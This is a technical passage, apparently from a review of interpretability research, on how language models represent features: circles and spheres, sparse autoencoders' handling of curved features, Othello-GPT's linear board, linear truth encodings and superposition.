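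The curve is also useful for making predictions. After finding one head that compares count and width, the team correctly predicted that there were others, because a single head could not produce enough curvature in the output.

### A sphere of stars

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for similar shapes in seven larger open models, with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from the eight directions of greatest variation in the activations to the objects' positions on a unit sphere, then used it to predict the position of an object left out of the fit.

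In six of the models, the best layers explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. gpt-oss-120b was the exception, although it could place over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree when asked for their coordinates. A flat star map did not explain the geometry. The signal nearly vanished from the eight main directions when the prompts were about other things, such as an object's age. Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't test whether moving a point on the sphere changes a model's answers. They also leave open what the sphere is for, since the models can give coordinates much more precisely than the sphere encodes them.

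Statistics of ordinary text may explain many of these shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. A table of such frequencies has the same entries in every row, shifted by one place each time. The main patterns (eigenvectors) of any such table are pairs of waves,

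$$\cos\frac{2\pi m j}{12} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi m j}{12},$$

where $j$ is the month and $m$ a whole number. A word-embedding method that keeps the strongest patterns and finds the pair with $m = 1$ among them will place the months on a circle. The circle persisted even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable behind the frequencies, which for months would presumably be the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the symmetries of musical chords.

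### The dispute over the word "linear"

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, the first version of the paper on circles, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) took the linear representation hypothesis to mean that all representations are one-dimensional lines, a claim that a circle refutes. Olah and others objected that a feature can be multi-dimensional and still combine with others by addition. Engels and colleagues retitled the version published at ICLR in 2025 *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. In a footnote, they agree with this distinction and say that discussion of their earlier draft led to a consensus on a two-part hypothesis.

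A circle could also be described as many one-dimensional features instead of a single feature. In his note for Anthropic, Olah observes that each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, which has a fixed meaning and works as a one-dimensional feature. A probe for Tuesday therefore still finds a direction. But there are infinitely many such rays, and none is privileged. Olah suggested that continuity would be a reason to prefer the multi-dimensional description, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. The ICLR paper reports a test of this kind in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a given day lies towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next.

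Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, still place curved features outside the linear representation hypothesis, partly because distances along a curve carry meaning that a list of directions leaves out. Yet their theoretical model keeps the hypothesis's claim that features add together, since it describes an activation as a sum of points from several curved surfaces. They don't assert that real networks fit this model.

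The evidence on whether curved features add is mixed. The two lengths in the line-break study seem to add well. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested this for a language model's representations of the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. It fitted a curve for each quantity while holding the other fixed, then combined the two curves to predict the activations for new pairs of values. The predictions did not match the real geometry. This is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than any circle is, because it bears directly on the claim that features add.

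### Why a circle differs from a sign-and-size code

If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the vector for Tuesday can be used as a linear probe. Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score lower, so a cut-off of 0.8 identifies Tuesday perfectly. The same method works for every day. In the worked example of softmax inhibition, however, no linear probe on the head's output can identify token B perfectly.

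The two codes also respond differently to scaling. Doubling the length of Tuesday's vector doesn't change its angle, so it still means Tuesday, only more intensely. In the worked example, lengthening the output enough changes its meaning from "B is present" to "B is absent". Finally, the day contributes the same vector whatever other features are active, while B's effect on the output depends on the carrier.

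BlueDot's puzzle network and the cones that Engels and colleagues found both use a plane. Distance from the centre encodes a separate feature, "country", in the puzzle network, but in the cones it measures the intensity of the feature itself.

Linear methods can pick out only some groups of points on a circle. A straight line can separate a group from the rest only if its points are neighbours, as Saturday and Sunday are. It can't separate the months with 30 days, because April, June, September and November are scattered around the circle. A layer that received only the circle as input would need a non-linear step to identify them.

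Steering in a straight line can also fail. The midpoint between the vectors for Tuesday and Friday is only 22 per cent as long as either vector, so the activation there represents any day only weakly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve moved the model's answers through the intermediate days in order, while the straight path led to combinations of probabilities far from those the model normally produces. The difference between the two paths should be small for neighbouring days, because the midpoint keeps 90 per cent of the length.

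### What curved features do to sparse autoencoders

An SAE can always reconstruct a circle with a lower sparsity penalty by adding directions. Suppose $n$ directions are evenly spaced around a unit circle and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the active entries. A point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs entries that add up to $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The improvement gets smaller as directions are added but never reaches zero, so a large SAE might use its entries to divide common circles ever more finely and fail to learn rarer features.

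Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this happens. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving a feature $n$ entries reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number $N$ of entries. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

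$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many entries would find only five times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs are in this regime. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how often the entries of published SAEs for Gemma 2 are active. The frequencies fell with rank at exponents between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they took to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own formula, however, the exponent should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative and would put these SAEs in the harmless regime. (They caution that these frequencies may not reflect those of the true features.)

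The value of $\beta$ depends on the shape. SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions had a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. When the distance from the centre also varied, extra entries stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each sign. The cones in GPT-2 vary in this way, so the second case seems more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues' result is also reassuring, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve into very similar ranges.

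SAEs still don't represent curves efficiently. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many entries it took to reconstruct known curves, including those for days, colours and temperatures. Reconstruction kept improving as they added entries well beyond the number of dimensions each curve occupies. They call this dilution, because the curve is spread across many partly redundant entries. For the curve representing calendar years, most SAEs learned some entries that respond to the last digit, and so repeat every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. Someone looking at these entries one by one could easily miss that they belong to a single curve.

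This may also explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles, which they could not account for. Their method assumes that directions belonging to the same feature point in similar ways. In tests on colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could not group the right entries by this similarity, but they could by using statistics on which entries are active together. When they applied these statistics to a whole SAE, they also found a curve that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

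## Why many representations turn out to be linear

Circles, onions and suppressors show that a model can store information without giving each feature its own direction. Yet linear probes and steering vectors still work on language models, and the best-known example of a non-linear representation in a transformer turned out to be linear when the features were defined differently.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

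In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from a list of the moves so far. The input contained no description of the board. They could still read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but only with non-linear probes. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board, which showed that it used the representation.

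Neel Nanda first argued in a blog post, *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, that the representation is linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work on the same network when each disc is labelled "mine" (for the player about to move) or "yours". The percentages below are the share of squares each probe classified correctly.

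| Probe and labels | In an early layer | In the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 88.6 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 94.8 | 99.6 |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at each move scores 61.8 per cent.

The first row makes sense if we write colour as a product. Let $t$ be $+1$ on odd moves and $-1$ on even ones, and let $r$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". The colour is then $t \times r$, with $+1$ for black. This is the XOR of two bits, and a network that stores $t$ and $r$ along separate directions has no separate direction for colour. A linear probe should therefore identify empty squares but do no better than chance on the colour of the others. Slightly under half the squares are empty on average over a game, so this probe would score about 73 per cent, close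 to the actual 75. The non-linear probe does better because it can compute the XOR.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. When they flipped the colour of a disc this way, the predictions had 0.10 errors per position on average, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method, which needs repeated optimisation against a non-linear probe, and 2.72 with no intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that a linear board representation influences the predicted moves at certain layers, and that in deeper models the encoding generally becomes more linear from layer to layer.

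"Mine" and "yours" are the natural labels for this task, because the rules are the same for both players and the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. Researchers had looked for "black" and "white" because people see the board that way. Nanda and colleagues also imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The linear description may be more natural, since Newton's law uses the squared distance.

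Redescribing a non-linear feature as linear can require more features. In Othello-GPT, the new description replaces one label per square with another, so the number of features stays the same. Describing suppressed carriers as linear features, however, requires a new feature for each combination of carrier and suppressors. A researcher who finds a non-linear feature should first look for a linear description, but that description explains little if it works only by adding many features.

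### A linear code for true and false

Several groups have found that a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in a language model's activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small one-layer transformer to show how this linear separation can arise.

Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In a true text, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a false text, both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair whether the text is true should therefore predict the last token better. If a fraction $\rho$ of the texts is true and there are many possible attributes, knowing this reduces the prediction loss by

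$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is one bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Real text offers a similar incentive if falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles with about 2 per cent of event mentions marked as certainly false, two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance.

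The simplest version of the model has fixed, perpendicular token embeddings and one head that attends equally to all tokens so far. Only the head's value matrix $W$ learns. Write $e$ for a token's embedding, $u$ for the direction that predicts it, and $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of subject $x$. After training, the matrix has roughly this effect:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

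All four coefficients are positive. The subject adds a prediction of its correct attribute and subtracts itself. The attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts the prediction of itself. These two contributions largely cancel for "France Paris" but not for "France Tokyo". If all the coefficients equal 1, the sum has length 0 for a true pair and length 2 for a false one.

At this stage, the size of the vector encodes whether the pair is true, and no linear probe can detect this, for the same reason as with XOR. When attention shares are equal, the activation at the attribute is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. The activations for "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" therefore have the same sum as those for "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". A linear probe's scores for the two sets of pairs must also have the same sum,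 so it cannot score both true pairs above both false ones.

The normalisation layer changes this by dividing the whole vector by its length, including the parts that are the same whether the text is true or false. Suppose the attribute's embedding and a vector that marks its position each have length 1. Together with the head's output, the vector has length $\sqrt{2}$ for a true pair and $\sqrt{2+4} = \sqrt{6}$ for a false one. (This folds the averaging factor into the weights and ignores the positions' contribution to the head's output.) After division, the component along the position vector is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.41 for false ones, so a linear probe with a cut-off between those numbers is always right. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that a perfect linear separator exists at the attribute with normalisation and that none exists without it.

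The same step makes the model's confidence depend on whether the text is true. At the second subject, the head's output predicts the attributes of both subjects. In a true text, the first attribute cancels the prediction for the first subject, leaving only the second subject's correct attribute. The resulting vector is shorter, so it is also scaled up more. In a false text, the correct attributes of the two subjects are predicted equally strongly.

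Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights, including the embeddings and the attention, on 512 subjects with $\rho = 0.99$. The model memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false until about batch 7,500, when the separation appeared abruptly. As in the simpler version, the probe worked only after normalisation. The separation took longer to appear when false texts were rarer, and it never appeared when there were none. Their theory predicts that it should appear even without false texts if attention stays uniform. However, the simplified model, when trained with trainable attention and no false texts, learned to attend only to the current token and so lost access to the first pair.

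Ravfogel and colleagues also tested some of the theory's predictions in Llama 3 8B. Putting two false statements before a factual prompt, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations raised it again. These results support the idea that the model has learned that false statements tend to occur together, but they don't confirm the detailed mechanism, which the researchers present as a proof of concept and probably only one of several possible mechanisms.

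### Normalisation and the hidden suppressor

The truth model has an unexpected consequence for softmax inhibition. In the worked example, a head writes $\pm 0.881v$ without token B and $\pm 0.047v$ with it, and no linear probe on this output can beat an AUC of 0.5 for B. Suppose the residual stream also contains the current token's embedding, with length 1 and perpendicular to $v$. Dividing by the length of the whole vector leaves a component along that embedding of

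$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.881^2}} = 0.750 \;\text{ without B,} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.047^2}} = 0.999 \;\text{ with B.}$$

A linear probe on the normalised vector now finds B perfectly. Many transformers normalise the residual stream just before each layer reads it, so probing only the unnormalised stream could miss a feature that is linear in the next layer's input. Probing both the raw and normalised vectors would be an easy precaution.

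In a larger network this effect may be too weak to matter. If the rest of the stream has length 10, B changes the component along the embedding by only 0.4 per cent, and any other feature that changes the length of the stream will easily mask that change.

### Next-token training and gradient descent

The truth model explains one linear feature. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) seeks an explanation that covers many. It treats each possible next token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so both "king" and "queen" can follow. The language model assigns a vector $f(d)$ to each context $d$ and a vector $g(c)$ to each token $c$, and the dot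 product $f(d)\cdot g(c)$ is the token's logit.

Their first argument concerns contexts that leave a concept open. Suppose the log-odds of male against female are some constant $K$ in every such context, whatever the other concepts are. Then

$$f(d)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big) = K = f(d)\cdot\big(g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})\big).$$

The two difference vectors have the same dot product with all these context vectors, so they are identical within the space that the context vectors span, and gender has one direction there. The condition holds when concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict for language modelling in general.

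Their second argument concerns contexts that determine the concept's value, such as male or female. If the next token must be male, "queen" should have probability zero. A softmax never outputs zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "king" and "queen" further apart. Earlier work on gradient descent shows that, with this kind of loss, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" turns towards the direction that separates male contexts from female ones by the widest margin. The contexts are the same for "man" and "woman", so both difference vectors turn towards the same direction.

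The theorem behind this second argument holds the context vectors fixed and uses a simplified loss. More importantly, the framework gives each context a freely adjustable vector and has no layers. Jiang and colleagues therefore conclude that linearity doesn't depend on the architecture, but this also means their theory covers only the final vector, which is the limit that Lee and colleagues warn about. The theory is compatible with the onion code, for example, because at the end of the reading phase the recurrent network has to predict only the first token, which is the token a linear probe can find in the ideal onion.

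The theory doesn't predict a direction for B either. In the worked example, the possible next tokens are P, N and O. There is a direction for "O rather than P" and one for "O rather than N", as the theory suggests. But B is present when O is more likely than both, which happens when the output along $v$ lies between $-0.3$ and $+0.3$, and no single flat boundary can separate that interval from the values on both sides of it. If B instead replaced P with one token and N with another, it would be a yes-or-no concept that separates two parallel pairs of tokens, and the theory would predict a direction for it.

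### What the architecture does not guarantee

A more common explanation is that the transformer's linear maps can easily extract linearly stored features. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a neuron in the next layer can select such a feature in one step, whereas a non-linear one would take more steps. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that linear features may emerge because matrix multiplication can easily extract a different set of them for each neuron.

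John Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against the stronger claim, which researchers sometimes make, that the residual stream is itself linear and so adding vectors to it must be meaningful. The stream at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. But if one adds a vector $v$ at layer 10, the later layers read a changed input and write something different, and neither $v$ nor any simple function of $v$ gives the total change. For example, adding 0.5 to the input of a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ has no effect when $x$ is 0 and raises its output by 0.5 when $x$ is 1. Hewitt also points out that every network is "linear" in the sense that one can write its current activation as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs. Without residual connections, the weights are one for the latest layer and zero for the rest.

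He also rejects the idea that layers "read linearly", since an MLP that begins with a linear map can still approximate complicated functions. The architecture does guarantee that the log-probabilities are linear in the final vector, apart from the normalising term.

Hewitt says that his note is not about the linear representation hypothesis, and he accepts that steering often works. He wants researchers to justify methods like steering by their results, not by the architecture. The truth model supports his view, because the same stored information cannot be read linearly on one side of a normalisation layer but can be read perfectly on the other.

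His objection doesn't refute the claim that linear features take less computation to use, though. A neuron can read a direction with one set of weights, while a layer of neurons has to compute an XOR before another neuron can use it. Gradient descent may well favor linear features for this reason, even though nothing forces it to.

In softmax inhibition, this preference applies only at B's own position. To give B a high score, the attention head has to detect it through a linear map on the activation at that position, so we should expect B to have a direction there, as it does in the worked example. At the position where the model makes its prediction, no later layer needs to read B because the suppression has already happened, so ease of reading gives us no reason to expect a direction for B there.

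### Interference from other features

Crowding may be another reason for models to prefer linear codes. If a model stores feature $j$ along a vector $a_j$ with strength $z_j$, a linear probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ returns

$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

and the sum at the end is interference. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/64$, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, the interference is typically about $\sqrt{100}/64 = 0.16$. That is small compared with a linear feature of strength 1.

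Interference would disrupt an onion code much more. In the toy version, the third token has a scale of only 0.16, which would be about the size of the interference. The recurrent networks that learned onions stored only one short sequence, and BlueDot's classifier had only eight features. A language model's residual stream holds far more features at once, so codes that depend on small differences in size should be harder to maintain there.

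Interference disrupts the sign-and-size code in the worked example less, because B changes the size by 0.834. With normally distributed interference of 0.16 and a cut-off halfway between the two sizes, the absolute value of the output along $v$ identifies B about 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for a linear feature of strength 0.881. With 1,000 other active features, the figures fall to roughly 73 and 81 per cent. The size code does worse because interference in either direction can make a small output look large.

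Even this modest disadvantage matters only if something reads B from the size of the output, which softmax inhibition doesn't require. The head shrinks its own output before other features can interfere, and the model then responds to a carrier that is already weak.

### How many features fit under linear reading

In their 2026 paper, Garg and colleagues calculate how much room linear reading needs. Suppose a model stores $m$ features linearly in $d$ dimensions, at most $k$ of them are active at once, and a read-out must return every feature's strength to within a fixed error. The required number of dimensions is of the order of

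$$k\log\frac{m}{k} \;\text{ with non-linear reading}, \qquad \text{between } \frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k} \text{ and } k^2\log m \;\text{ with linear reading}.$$

If every pair of feature vectors has a dot product below $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features together cause an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in a linear reading. Random directions achieve this with about $k^2\log m$ dimensions, which gives an upper limit on the number of dimensions linear reading needs.

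The lower limit is harder to prove because features may use different directions for storage and reading, and some arrangement of these directions might avoid the interference. Garg and colleagues first show that if $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with interference above $\varepsilon/k$. They then use a theorem from graph theory to show that at least $2k$ features interfere this much with a single feature. At least $k$ of these shift its read-out in the same direction, and when they are all active, the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. They also prove that the lower limit still applies if the features are binary and each probe has its own cut-off, so adding a simple activation function after the probe doesn't greatly reduce the dimension needed.

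Both limits depend on $m$ only through its logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This removes one objection to the linear representation hypothesis, that a few thousand dimensions are too few for all of a language model's features. But doubling the number of *active* features roughly quadruples the dimensions required for linear reading, while only doubling those required for non-linear reading. The bounds are therefore a reason to read non-linearly when a model has many active features.

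The bounds also cover the worst combination of active features. In the example with 100 active features, the contributions partly cancel, so interference typically grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. A model that tolerates occasional errors can work with far fewer dimensions than the worst case requires.

Since Garg and colleagues assume linear storage throughout, their results put no limit on codes like BlueDot's "country" or on softmax inhibition.

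### Why some XORs are linearly readable

If a model stores two bits along separate directions and computes nothing further, no linear probe can read their XOR. But in January 2024, Sam Marks reported that linear probes could read XORs of apparently unrelated features in language models. This was puzzling because 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and there would be little reason for a model to compute the XOR of every pair.

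Computation in superposition is one possible explanation. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes how a single MLP layer can compute the AND of many pairs of features at once, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. The XOR of two features is then a linear combination of the features and their AND: $\text{XOR}(p,q) = p + q - 2\,\text{AND}(p,q)$.

To see how the neurons can suffice, suppose a layer has 16,000 of them and each neuron adds up a random 3 per cent of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. About 14 neurons receive any given pair $p$ and $q$. If no other feature that reaches such a neuron is active, its output is

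$$\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1) = \text{AND}(p, q).$$

A probe can average these 14 neurons. Suppose ten features are active in total. The average is then about 1.24 when $p$ and $q$ are both on, 0.27 when only one is on and 0.04 when neither is, so a cut-off of 0.75 usually gives the right answer. The same 16,000 neurons do this for almost all 50 million pairs. (This leaves out any interference in the layer's input.)

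The neurons in this example are connected at random, and nothing was designed for a particular pair of features. A readable XOR may therefore be just a by-product of mixing features.

Such by-products do not always appear. In Othello-GPT, "black" is the XOR of "mine" and the turn, yet the linear probe for colour did hardly better than guessing on occupied squares. This may be because the explanation above applies only when most features are off. In the middle of a game, more than 30 squares are occupied, and each counts as an active feature.

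The same kind of by-product could make a suppressor linearly readable in a deeper model. If an MLP layer follows the attention layer in the worked example, some of its neurons will probably respond to outputs along $+v$ and others to outputs along $-v$, for reasons unrelated to B. Their sum tracks the size of the head's output, so a linear probe on the neurons can find B. In BlueDot's network, "country" became linearly readable again one layer later in a similar way. Softmax inhibition is therefore most likely to hide a token from linear probes placed between the attention layer and the next MLP, or in a model with no later MLP.

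### Doubts about superposition in neurons

Researchers disagree about whether trained models compute in superposition. In November 2026, Linsefors gave two reasons, beyond those discussed earlier, to doubt that MLP neurons do. She thinks the work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the network. She also notes that VPD, Goodfire's method for breaking a network's weights into simpler parts, finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers performed many more computations than they have neurons, one would expect more parts, provided VPD can find them.

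Two other studies from the same month offer similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise present neurons as sparse, predictable units that can be described concisely.

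The evidence that neurons have one main job depends on what counts as one job. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that nearly 90 per cent of these sides have one main job. Neel Nanda objected that this definition of one job is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures to him.

If Linsefors is right, the explanation for why probes can read XORs needs revision, because it relies on neurons that mix unrelated features. Weak mixing might be enough for a probe, even in a neuron with one main function. One could test this in a model where such probes succeed by deleting each neuron's smaller input weights and checking whether the XORs become unreadable before the model's predictions get worse. Neither result would weaken the case for linear storage in the residual stream, where Linsefors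 does expect superposition. These findings about neurons also don't show how common softmax inhibition is, because it happens in the attention layers.
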